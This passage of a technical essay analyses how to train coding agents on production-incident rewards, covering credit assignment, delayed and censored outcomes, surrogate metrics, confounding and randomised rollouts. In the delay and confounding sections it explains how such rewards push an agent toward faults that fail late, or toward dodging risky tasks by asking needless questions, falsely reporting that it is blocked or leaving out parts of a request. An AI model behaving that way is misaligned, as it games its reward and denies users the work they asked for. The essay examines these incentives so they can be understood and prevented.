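A company could instead penalize only the defect and ignore conditions that sound software would have handled. Microsoft reasons roughly this way when it calls the combination of maintenance, Teams traffic and peak load "within normal operating parameters". The July fix would then receive the whole penalty, which seems right.

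The rule requires separating the defect from the trigger, the event that sets it off. A search for recent changes tends to find the trigger. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) summarises what the companies reported after three large outages in late 2025. At Cloudflare, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. The duplicates made a configuration file too large for the software that read it, which crashed instead of handling the error. The permissions change was the trigger, and the defect was in the code that read the file.

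At Amazon Web Services, two copies of the same automation worked on an internet address record at the same time. One stalled and then applied an old plan, and the other, while cleaning up, deleted the record that had just gone live. The defect was a latent race condition, a fault that appears only when processes run in a particular order. Timing triggered the failure, so blaming the latest change would probably have punished someone who had nothing to do with it.

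The Azure outage of 29 October 2025 shows how the label can change during an investigation. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), the service notice for the incident, gave the preliminary root cause as "a problematic configuration change". Microsoft's preliminary report then described a software defect that had let the faulty configuration through, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. In the explanation that paddo quotes, Microsoft called the customer configuration "valid and non-malicious". Two versions of the control system had processed it, producing settings that triggered a dormant bug. A reward computed from the first notice would have applied to the configuration change, while one computed from the later explanation would have applied to the code containing the bug.

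Even with all the facts, people can disagree about which event was the defect. When a service crashes on a large configuration file, the code that crashed is at fault if the service should handle any file, but the change that made the file so large is at fault if it exceeded a size limit the team had agreed on. The incident log doesn't record that agreement, so someone has to decide what the software should have withstood before the reward can be assigned.

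### Which of the agent's decisions

Suppose the company has charged the right change. The reward is still one number for everything the agent wrote while making it. An attempt $a$ consists of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the attempt's contribution to the policy gradient becomes

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w_t\mid h_t)$$

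Here $h_t$ is everything in the agent's context before token $t$, including tool outputs. The factor $R-b$ is the same for every token, so if an agent wrote 200,000 tokens and 20 of them caused the defect, the other 99.99% get the same factor as the faulty ones.

Two incidents a month are too few for this to average out. Suppose half of the agent's 2,000 monthly changes use a logging library that had nothing to do with either incident. With the earlier weights of −0.999 and +0.001, the weights of all changes that use the library add up to −1 if both charged changes use it, 0 if only one does, and +1 if neither does. So in half of such months, training pushes for or against an irrelevant library about as hard as it pushes against a real defect in a single change.

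Developers have several ways to make the signal more precise. PPO, mentioned earlier, usually trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from any point in the attempt. If the prediction drops sharply after one step, training discourages that step more strongly. But when two changes in 2,000 cause incidents, a critic that always predicts "no incident" is right 99.9% of the time and doesn't help identify which steps are dangerous.

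In a sandbox, a developer can also rerun the agent several times from a point midway through an attempt. If the agent usually succeeds when restarted just before a step but usually fails when restarted just after it, that step was probably a mistake. To do the same in production, the company would have to release several versions of the same change to users, some of them faulty.

Penalising only the message in which the agent wrote the faulty line is simpler, but it repeats SZZ's assumption on a smaller scale. The agent may have made the real mistake much earlier, for instance by skipping a file that explained how the lock worked, and the faulty line may have been reasonable given what it had read. If the mistake was forgetting to write a check, there is no faulty line to trace.

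Cursor used a more flexible method to train Composer 2.5, because a single reward over hundreds of thousands of tokens is "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". Its example is an agent that calls a tool that isn't available, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools exist, into the context just before the mistake. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Cursor then uses the model with the hint as a teacher, and trains the same model without the hint, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities for that one message. Cursor also still trains on the usual reward for the whole attempt.

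This method can teach the agent to do something it left out, because the hint raises the probability of text the agent never wrote. Cursor applied it to behaviours from coding style to communication, but the announcement does not separate its effect from those of the other changes to Composer 2.5. A bad tool call is also an easy case, because the error message shows where the mistake is and what kind of hint would help.

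For an incident, someone has to decide where the hint goes and what it contains. For the July fix, it might go where the agent planned its load tests, with a reminder that the newest gateway servers have more cores than the test machines. Microsoft's engineers could write that hint only after the outage. It would also give the teacher a fact the student may have had no way of knowing, and the student could learn to assume powerful hardware everywhere. A hint to look up the hardware before testing would be safer, because the agent could have followed it in July.

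## Incidents that arrive after the training update

The July update behind the Microsoft 365 outage ran for more than three months before it did visible harm. A training system that scored changes after a week, or even 90 days, would have recorded it as a success.

### No incident yet

Suppose a company releases a change and computes its reward seven days later. If the change has caused an incident by then, the company knows the outcome, but otherwise it knows only that any incident will take more than seven days to appear. Statisticians call the second case a censored observation, because the record stops while the event could still happen. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

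A reward of −1 for an incident and 0 otherwise ignores this and scores the change as a success.

How much this matters depends on how long incidents take to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days. This means that a fault which hasn't surfaced yet is equally likely to surface on any given day, however old it is. The share of incidents that appear within $t$ days is

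$$F(t)=1-e^{-t/60}$$

A 7-day window includes 11% of the incidents, and a 90-day window includes 78%. To include 95%, the company would have to wait about 180 days. The changes made by the agent in the earlier example cause two incidents a month, but a company using the 7-day window would attribute one to it only about every four and a half months.

### Modelling whether and when

Online advertisers have the same problem when they predict which users will buy something after seeing an advertisement, because the purchase can come up to a month later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) uses one model for whether the purchase ever happens and a second for how long it takes. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) gives the formulas, which also work for incidents.

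Let $p$ be the probability that a change ever causes an incident, and let $\lambda$ be the daily rate at which such incidents surface, which is 1/60 in the example. Both can depend on features of the change, such as which service it touches. A change that caused an incident after $d$ days contributes

$$p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

to the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record under the model. A change that is $u$ days old and has caused no incident contributes

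$$(1-p)+p\,e^{-\lambda u}$$

The first term covers the case where the change is harmless, and the second covers the case where its incident is still to come. Multiplying the contributions of all changes gives the full likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the $p$ and $\lambda$ that maximize it. Yoshikawa and Imai do this by alternating between two steps. They use the current estimates to calculate how likely each open case is to end in the event, then re-estimate the model with those probabilities as partial labels.

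For an open change, that probability is

$$P(\text{incident still to come})=\frac{p\,e^{-\lambda u}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda u}}$$

If 1 change in 1,000 eventually causes an incident, a week without one lowers a change's remaining risk by only about a tenth, to 0.089%, and 90 days without one lowers it to 0.022%. Chapelle's model treats a case that has been open for a long time as a negative and leaves out a recent open case because it is too early to tell.

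The exponential curve often fits delays poorly. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real purchase delays can be periodic and differ from case to case, so they replaced the exponential with a flexible curve learned from the data. Incident delays are probably irregular too, since many faults cause incidents only when traffic peaks, a monthly billing run starts or a certificate expires.

A harder problem is that a short record can't show whether an agent causes few incidents or causes incidents that appear slowly. When $u$ is small, the share of changes that have caused an incident is approximately $p\lambda u$, so the product of $p$ and $\lambda$ can be estimated but not each one separately. For example, an agent with 1 eventual incident per 1,000 changes and an average delay of 60 days causes 0.110 incidents per 1,000 changes in the first week. An agent with 2 eventual incidents per 1,000 changes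 and an average delay of 120 days causes 0.113. Nobody could tell from a week of data that the second agent will cause twice as many incidents. Advertisers can learn the delay curve from purchases that mostly arrive within days, but a company with two incidents a month would need years to learn its own.

### Late failures score better

The share of incidents that a window misses depends on how the software fails, so the undercount is larger for some agents than for others. It would do limited harm if it affected all agents equally. The two agents in the table each write changes that eventually cause 24 incidents a year, and differ only in the average delay before an incident.

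| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 5 days | 60 days |
| Eventual incidents from a year of changes | 24 | 24 |
| Counted with a 7-day window | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| Counted with a 90-day window | 24.0 | 18.6 |

With the 7-day window, Agent B could write nearly seven times as many faulty changes as Agent A and get the same score. The same applies when a single agent can write a change in two ways. If both eventually fail with probability $p$, the expected reward is $-0.75p$ for the one that fails early and $-0.11p$ for the one that fails late, so the policy gradient shifts probability towards the second. A memory leak that takes weeks to exhaust a server therefore scores better than a crash on the first day. Training can reduce the penalty by making faults rarer or by making them cause failures later.

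Tests and canary releases make this worse in one respect, because they remove many of the faults that show up quickly, so those that reach all users tend to be slow. Slow faults can also be harder to undo, as with Microsoft's July update.

### The cost of waiting

A company could use a longer window, but if it produced a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, a 60-day delay would span 288 checkpoints. The agent would meanwhile have written about 4,000 more changes, possibly with the same mistake in many of them. The penalty would also apply to text written by a model 288 versions old. Jackson and colleagues keep their training data close to on-policy partly because they expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Importance weights can correct for some of the difference between versions, but they add noise.

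*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) gives a rough theoretical estimate of how much delay hurts a learner. It measures the harm as regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If each choice's outcomes always come from the same distribution, delay adds regret in proportion to $G$, the largest number of decisions still waiting for their outcome at any one time. For a given $G$, this added regret doesn't keep growing as the learner makes more decisions.

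Without that assumption, their guarantee is weaker. If a learner without delay has regret of at most $f(n)$ after $n$ decisions, the guarantee with delay is approximately

$$(1+G)\,f\!\left(\frac{n}{1+G}\right)$$

The algorithm does this by running many copies of the learner, each of which waits for the result of its last decision before making another. When $f(n)$ grows like $\sqrt n$, which is typical, the guarantee worsens by a factor of $\sqrt{1+G}$. With a 90-day window and 2,000 changes a month, about 6,000 changes are waiting for results at any time, and the factor is about 77. The guarantee limits the loss of a fairly simple learner. It doesn't predict how a language model would do, but it shows why the stability of the environment matters. A production service is somewhere between the two cases, because its code, traffic and hardware keep changing.

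Both results assume that each outcome eventually arrives labeled with the decision it belongs to, so the attribution problem applies here too. The second also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the decision, which latent defects violate. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites several later algorithms designed to do well in both kinds of environment and to withstand excessive delays, though no such algorithm can learn from an incident before it happens.

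### Moving the penalty to the step that earned it

Two methods from 2019 take a late reward and assign it to earlier steps. In RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, a model learns to predict the final reward from the steps taken so far, and the agent receives the change in that prediction at each step. Suppose the predicted risk of an incident rises from 0.1% to 2% when a coding agent removes a limit on retries. That step gets −0.019 straight away. If the incident happens, a further −0.98 is left over, and if it doesn't, +0.02 is left over. When the prediction is accurate these remainders average out to zero:

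$$0.02\times(-0.98)+0.98\times 0.02=0$$

Training could therefore drop them and avoid most of the noise from rare incidents. However, the predictor needs many finished cases with incidents among them. With two incidents in 2,000 changes, it may learn never to predict one, like the critic discussed earlier.

Hindsight credit assignment, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, starts from the outcome and asks how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a measure of how much the action changed the risk:

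$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{incident})}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{incident}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{incident}\mid s)}$$

If an agent skips the load test in 10% of its attempts at one kind of task, but in 40% of the attempts that led to incidents, skipping the test makes an incident four times as likely as average. This estimate is valid only if the comparison stays within one kind of situation, the agent sometimes runs the test and sometimes skips it there, and there are enough incidents to estimate the 40%. Five months would supply about ten incidents, spread over every kind of task the agent does.

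Neither method shortens the wait for the first incidents. A predictor trained on those incidents could score new changes immediately, but the agent would then be training on predictions made from early evidence.

### Early measurements as stand-ins

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. For a software change, it could be the error rate on the first day, a rollback within a week, or whether the new code is still there after a month. Companies that run online experiments routinely use surrogates. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a summary of lessons from industry, the simplest kind uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of the long-run effect.

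Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into one prediction. Let $Y$ be the late outcome, such as whether a change causes an incident within a year. Let $S$ be the early measurements, $X$ what the company knows before release, and $A$ the version of the agent that wrote the change. In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), slightly simplified, the index and the estimate for agent version $a$ are

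$$\mu(S,X)=E[Y\mid S,X],\qquad E[Y(a)]=E\big[\,E[\mu(S,X)\mid A=a,X]\,\big]$$

The company first learns $\mu$ from old records in which the late outcome is known. It then runs the new agent for a short time, puts each change's early measurements into $\mu$, and averages the predictions. The formula is correct under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: in the short experiment, among changes with the same $X$, the choice of agent has nothing to do with how the change would have turned out anyway.
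- Surrogacy: once $S$ and $X$ are known, knowing which agent wrote the change adds nothing to the prediction of $Y$.
- Comparability: the relation between early measurements and late outcomes is the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that the last two assumptions require the relation between early and late outcomes to stay constant, across agents in one case and across datasets in the other. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) warns that assumptions of this kind can be hard to verify. Surrogacy looks particularly doubtful for coding agents, because a defect that nothing has triggered yet doesn't affect the early measurements. If one agent writes more of these latent defects than another, $S$ can't reflect the difference.

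The surrogate index has worked well in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), its estimates became indistinguishable, after the first month, from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers based only on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the index to 200 A/B tests at Netflix and concluded that it detected enough of the real effects that faster testing was worth the loss in reliability. But customers usually watch or pay less before they leave, whereas a latent defect produces no such sign. People also used the index for a limited number of decisions in these cases. A training procedure applies it thousands of times and shifts the model towards whatever the index overrates.

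### Better early, worse later

An early measure can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose an old agent and a new agent each write 1,000 changes to similar services. The new agent adds automatic retries nearly everywhere. These let requests succeed despite brief faults, but they overload a service that is already struggling.

| | Old agent | New agent |
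|---|---|---|
| Changes without errors in the first week | 900 | 950 |
| Later incidents among them | 9 (1%) | 38 (4%) |
| Changes with errors in the first week | 100 | 50 |
| Later incidents among them | 10 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| Total later incidents | 19 | 48 |

The early error rate is a misleading surrogate for comparing these agents. The new agent halves it but causes two and a half times as many incidents, even though, for both agents, a change with early errors is much more likely to cause an incident later. A surrogate index learned from the old agent's records would predict $950\times 0.01+50\times 0.10=14.5$ incidents for the new agent, wrongly indicating an improvement.

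Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, produced the same reversal in a simulated marketplace that chooses which of five messages to send to its users. They gave the largest boost in the early measure to the message with the worst final outcome. The early measure and the final outcome had a correlation of +0.77 across individual users, but they ranked the five messages in exactly opposite orders (a correlation of −1.0). A system that chose the message with the best early results did 50% worse on the final outcome than random choice, and the result was similar with 3 to 20 messages.

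They advise checking whether the options that look better early also turn out better in the end, since a correlation across individual cases can't show this. In their own live system, the correlation across five messages was −0.80, but with so few messages the estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion. For a coding agent, the options would be different versions of the agent or different ways of writing a change. To run this check, the company would need to know each option's eventual incident rate, which is the information the surrogate was meant to replace.

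Surrogate methods can also overestimate long-term effects when an unobserved factor influences both the early and the late outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows. For example, a quiet service has few early errors and few later incidents whichever agent works on it. The correlation between the two then exaggerates how many later incidents an agent would prevent by reducing early errors.

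### Combining early and late evidence

Some newer methods relax the surrogacy assumption by using late outcomes from old data as well. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the expected late reward into two parts:

$$q(X,a,S)=g(X,S)+h(X,a,S)$$

The first part is what the early measurements can explain. The second is the remaining effect of the action $a$, which is zero if surrogacy holds. LOPE estimates the first part by giving more weight to old records whose early measurements the new policy would produce more often, and it estimates the second part with a predictive model. LOPE's estimates are right on average if surrogacy holds, or if the model correctly predicts the differences between actions that have the same early measurements.

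In simulations with 1,000 records and a moderate violation of surrogacy, LOPE's squared error was 71% lower than that of a surrogate-only method. Saito and colleagues also tested LOPE on about four million users of a music streaming service, who received recommendations from one of three policies. The next best method's error was 9% to 15% higher than LOPE's. The late outcome in that test was the number of streams on day 21, predicted partly from day 7 data, which is much easier to predict than an outage months ahead. LOPE also still requires comparability to hold.

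*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) addresses the open cases. Standard estimators treat the end of observation as if it were the event, so they underestimate the time until the event. Giving every open change a reward of 0 makes the opposite error. The paper's correction divides by $G(t)$, which is now the probability that a case is still under observation after $t$ days. If the company has followed only half of its changes for 90 days, each of those that reached day 90 without an incident counts twice.

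This correction requires that the reason a change stops being tracked is unrelated to when it would have failed. Engineers break that condition when they rewrite code because they distrust it. The estimate also becomes very noisy when $G(t)$ is small and is undefined when $G(t)$ is zero. If an agent gets new weights every five hours, the current version has no changes that are 90 days old, so any estimate of its 90-day record has to come from older versions or from a statistical model.

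### How long agent-written code survives

Code survival is the surrogate with the most public data, and Cursor's A/B test reported a version of it. Researchers usually compare agents and people with a hazard ratio, which is the likelihood that an agent's lines are modified or deleted at any given moment, divided by the same likelihood for human lines. A ratio above 1 means that agent code is changed sooner.

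Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. The ratio of changes in agent code to changes in human code was 1.11 overall, which was not statistically different from 1, but 1.49 for corrective changes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks for both groups, so an observation window of a month or two may catch many ordinary bugs. But a bug fix isn't an incident, and the most damaging faults may follow a different schedule.

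*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.83 across 648,959 lines in 215 projects, meaning that agent code lasted longer. The difference was significant only when each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project) counted equally, not when each line did. Half of the lines that were eventually modified had lasted more than about 40 days, so survival is itself a fairly slow signal.

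*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, tested how much such choices affect the result. For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, the ratio across projects was 0.90 when they counted lines, 1.19 when they counted pull requests and 1.56 when they counted blocks of adjacent lines. A single pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines. Each way of counting is defensible, but a reward based on lines would favour Devin's code over human code, while one based on pull requests or blocks would penalize it. When the researchers compared code only within the same project and accounted for the similarity of lines from one project, they found no detectable difference between Devin's code and human code under any of 22 sets of choices. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, did tend to last longer than human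 code.

Code survival would be a poor reward even with perfect counting. After correcting for classification errors, the researchers estimated that about one modification in four fixes a defect. The rest include new features and adaptations to other software, and an agent shouldn't lose reward because its users wanted another feature. Code can also survive because nobody uses it, or because it is so tangled that nobody wants to change it.

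Counting only bug fixes would be closer to what a company cares about, but it requires deciding which modifications are fixes. When the researchers applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 if simple keyword rules did most of the labelling and 1.37 if language models did. Neither figure was statistically significant, but a training procedure would use either one regardless, so the choice of labelling method would have decided whether agent code was rewarded or penalized.

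## Confounding and randomised rollouts

A company that compares two agents by their incident records can rank them in the wrong order, because the agents may not have done the same work. This can happen even if the company records every incident, waits long enough for all of them to appear and attributes each one to the right change.

When a company measures how the choice of agent affects incidents, task risk is a confounder because it influences both. Managers consider risk when they decide which agent gets a task, and riskier work causes incidents more often. The choice of agent is therefore correlated with the number of incidents even if both agents write equally good code.

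### The better agent with the worse record

In this example, two agents each make 20,000 changes, but Agent B gets most of the risky ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| Incidents from routine changes | 9 (0.05%) | 1 (0.025%) |
| Risky changes | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Incidents from risky changes | 20 (1%) | 80 (0.5%) |
| All incidents | 29 (0.145%) | 81 (0.405%) |

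Agent B fails half as often as Agent A on both kinds of work, yet its overall failure rate is 2.8 times as high. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the company trusted the overall rates and gave all 40,000 changes to Agent A, it should expect 191 incidents, compared with about 96 if it gave them all to Agent B.

A reward based on the overall rate would also push an agent to avoid risky work. Agent B could halve its rate by halving its faults on every kind of task, which is hard. If it avoided the risky tasks, its rate would fall by 94% with no improvement in its code. An agent can avoid a task by asking needless questions, reporting that it is blocked, or leaving out the dangerous part of the request.

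Composer's broken tool calls probably came from the same mechanism. Avoided tasks get a weight of zero if the company leaves them out of the training data. With Agent A's average reward of −0.00145 as the baseline, the average weight is −0.00855 for its attempts at risky tasks and +0.00095 for its attempts at routine tasks, so training discourages only the risky attempts. If the agent has no way to avoid a task, the negative weights apply to everything it might write for that task and mostly cancel out over many attempts.

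Task difficulty is the most obvious confounder, but there are others. A strict reviewer removes faults before release, so an agent whose work always goes to that reviewer looks safer than it is. The age of a service also matters, but its effect is hard to predict because an old service's worst bugs may have been fixed years ago, or the service may depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Heavy traffic exposes faults sooner, which makes an agent that works on busy services look worse. Some companies also freeze releases before their busiest weeks and allow only urgent fixes. An agent that started work during a freeze would have a record made up of hurried repairs under peak load.

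### Rejected changes and shared systems

Only released changes have production outcomes, so an agent's record also depends on what reviewers reject. Suppose Agent C writes 10 faulty changes in 1,000, all too subtle for reviewers to catch. Agent D writes 30, but reviewers reject 25 of them. Agent C then releases 10 faults in 1,000 changes and Agent D releases 5 in 975, so because of review, the agent that wrote three times as many faulty changes has about half the failure rate. If reviewers became too busy and approved everything, Agent D's rate would rise almost sixfold while Agent C's would stay the same. A reward based only on production outcomes never penalizes the 25 faults that reviewers caught.

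One agent's changes can also affect another agent's results. Like most methods for learning decision rules from past records, the one in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) assumes that the outcome of each case depends only on the treatment that case received. Software on shared systems often violates this assumption. If Agent A adds retries that overload a shared database, Agent B's services will fail too. Incidents rise for both agents, so a comparison between them underestimates the harm Agent A did.

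### Studies of AI code and outages

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 link AI coding tools to production failures. Companies with products to sell produced most of these studies, but the larger problem is that none of the studies controlled who used AI or what work they used it for.

The most careful statistics come from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), for which Google Cloud and several sponsors surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. The researchers measured AI adoption by how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it with a problem. They measured instability by the share of releases that needed immediate intervention and the share that were unplanned responses to an incident. DORA added the second instability measure in 2024 because the first behaved like an outlier among its delivery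 metrics, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025).

Among people with similar traits, environments and processes, those with higher AI adoption reported more instability. DORA's 2024 research had put the increase at 7.2% for every 25% rise in adoption. The researchers used a causal diagram to decide which variables to adjust for, but they call their results "principled comparisons" because the data are observational. The survey does not show whether AI wrote the changes that failed. The adoption score also includes trust in AI. People whose AI-written code has just caused an outage probably trust AI less, which would lower their score and hide part of the association.

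Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses engineering records from 22,000 developers instead of a survey. Faros, which sells software for analysing such records, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two of highest. Incidents per merged pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-adoption quarters.

That figure is hard to reconcile with others in the same report. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed constant, incidents per merged pull request would have risen by only about 36%. Given the rise in monthly incidents, the headline figure would require merged pull requests to have fallen by more than half. The numbers may come from different groups of teams, or they may be averages of each team's percentage change, in which a team that goes from one incident to five counts as a 400%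 increase.

Pull requests also became 51.3% larger, while bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, so at face value, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros plans to examine in a later edition whether the deterioration remains after accounting for pull request size.

Comparing each team with itself removes permanent differences between teams. But AI adoption has mostly risen over time, so the method is close to a before-and-after comparison, and its results also reflect whatever else changed, such as traffic, deadlines or how carefully the team logged incidents. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) adds that the ratio does not connect any incident to a particular change. AI agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own initiative, so the study mostly concerns developers who use AI tools rather than agents that work alone.

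Faros argues that its records are better evidence than DORA's survey, because surveys capture how developers feel about their work. Records are probably better for counting incidents, but they are just as vulnerable to confounding.

Surveys of managers give weaker evidence. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies knew of a production incident or outage in the previous six months that was linked to AI coding tools. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, a debugging company, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

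The 81% figure has no human baseline for comparison. A company that releases 6,000 AI-written changes in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident even if only 1 change in 3,600 causes one. That incident rate is less than a third of the one assumed for the agent with 2,000 changes a month.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders. Of these, 94% rated AI code as better than human code at review, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI code. Both findings could be true if faults in AI code are harder to see. But as paddo points out, the survey did not match reviewed changes with their later failures.

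Clean comparisons are also becoming harder to find. AI now writes more than half of merged code and nearly all developers use it, according to DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), so the developers who don't are probably unusual in other ways. Companies change their safeguards as they adopt AI. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity when its monthly merged changes more than doubled. If incidents there fell afterwards, the cause could be better models or better safeguards.

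*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that success rates on main branches have recovered from a five-year low, based on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. These runs check code before release, so they give no direct evidence about outages.

### Adjusting for recorded differences

If the company has recorded the confounders, it can compare the agents on the same mix of work. Let $r_{a,x}$ be the incident rate of agent $a$ on tasks of kind $x$, and $P(x)$ the share of all tasks that are of that kind. The adjusted rate is

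$$r_a^{\text{adj}}=\sum_x P(x)\,r_{a,x}$$

In the two-agent example, 55% of all tasks are routine and 45% are risky. The adjusted rates are 0.478% for Agent A and 0.239% for Agent B, which puts them in the right order.

A training procedure can make the same correction through the baseline, by subtracting the agent's expected reward on each kind of task instead of one average for all tasks. Attempts at risky tasks then have an average weight of zero, so training no longer pushes the agent to avoid them. A risky change that causes no incident also gets a higher weight than a routine one.

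Adjustment requires each agent to have done some of each kind of work. If Agent B had done every risky task, the records would contain no risky work by other agents to compare with its own. The company also must not adjust for anything that the agent itself affects. If teams give AI tools bigger tasks, for example, pull request size is a confounder and the company should adjust for it. But if AI tools write more code for the same task, size is part of their effect, and adjusting for it would hide some of the harm. Both are probably true to some extent, which makes it hard to decide how to treat size.

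The main weakness of adjustment is that it corrects only for what someone recorded. Kallus and Zhou describe a well-known failure in medicine. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced cases of coronary heart disease in women by 40–50%. But the organisers of a randomised trial stopped the hormone part early because that group had a dangerously high rate of heart disease.

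A hidden factor could also make the adjusted result in the two-agent example wrong. Suppose 100 of the 18,000 risky tasks are traps that either agent would get wrong, and neither agent fails on any other risky task. Managers sense the danger in some of the traps and give 80 to Agent B and 20 to Agent A. The company would then see the incidents the table shows for risky tasks, even though the agents are equally good. If there were also ten traps among the routine tasks, and nine of them went to Agent A, that would explain the remaining incidents.

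This would not take extreme favouritism. Risky tasks in general went to Agent B at odds of 8 to 1, and the traps went to it at odds of 4 to 1, so the hidden factor changed the odds by a factor of two. A sensitivity analysis asks how large that factor would have to be to overturn a result. Kallus and Zhou use a model that Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, trace to a 2006 paper by Tan. Let $\tilde e$ be the probability that a task went to a given agent, judging only by the recorded features, and let $e$ be the true probability, which may also depend on how the task would turn out. The model assumes

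$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)}\le\Gamma$$

A $\Gamma$ of 1 means no hidden confounding. The company cannot learn the true value from the data, but it can get a sense of it by leaving out a variable it did record, such as the age of the service, and seeing how much the odds change. If leaving out that one variable changes the odds by a factor of three, a $\Gamma$ of 2 is quite plausible.

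Kallus and Zhou's method considers every situation that $\Gamma$ allows and picks the policy with the best worst-case result relative to current practice. If $\Gamma$ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the new policy does no worse than the old one, apart from sampling error. Suppose the company currently gives all its work to Agent A. With $\Gamma$ above 2, switching to Agent B could be a loss, so the method would stay with Agent A. More data of the same kind would not resolve this uncertainty. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) make such worst-case estimates more efficient, but the user still has to choose how much hidden confounding to allow for. A training procedure that respected these limits would often leave the agent unchanged.

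### Assigning tasks at random

The company can avoid the guesswork by assigning each task to an agent at random. Managers then no longer decide who gets the dangerous work, so a task's risk doesn't affect which agent gets it. Random assignment also deals with confounders nobody has thought of, because on average both agents get the same share of traps, old services and strict reviewers.

However, incidents are so rare that a random comparison needs a very large number of changes. If the true incident rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of changes each agent has to make is approximately

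$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, $n$ is about 47,000, and the company would expect 47 incidents from one agent and about 24 from the other. The table assumes 2,000 changes a month, split equally between the agents.

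| Fall in incident rate | Changes per agent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 | under 1 month |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 5 months |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 months |
| 0.1% to 0.09% | 1.5 million | 124 years |

The experiment is easy at Prime Video's rate of about 5% of commits. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would need almost four years to detect an agent that is twice as safe, and it could never detect the modest improvements that a single round of training is likely to produce. The agent would also keep changing during the experiment, since training with a checkpoint every five hours would produce nearly 6,900 new versions in that time.

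Dividing the tasks into routine and risky before randomising guarantees that each agent gets a fair share of both, but in the two-agent example it would reduce the noise by less than 1%, because nearly all the noise comes from how rare incidents are. Running the experiment only on risky tasks helps much more, as the second row of the table shows, though the result then applies only to those tasks. A larger experiment helps most. A company as large as Meta could collect 94,000 changes in about a week, though it would still have to wait for the incidents to appear.

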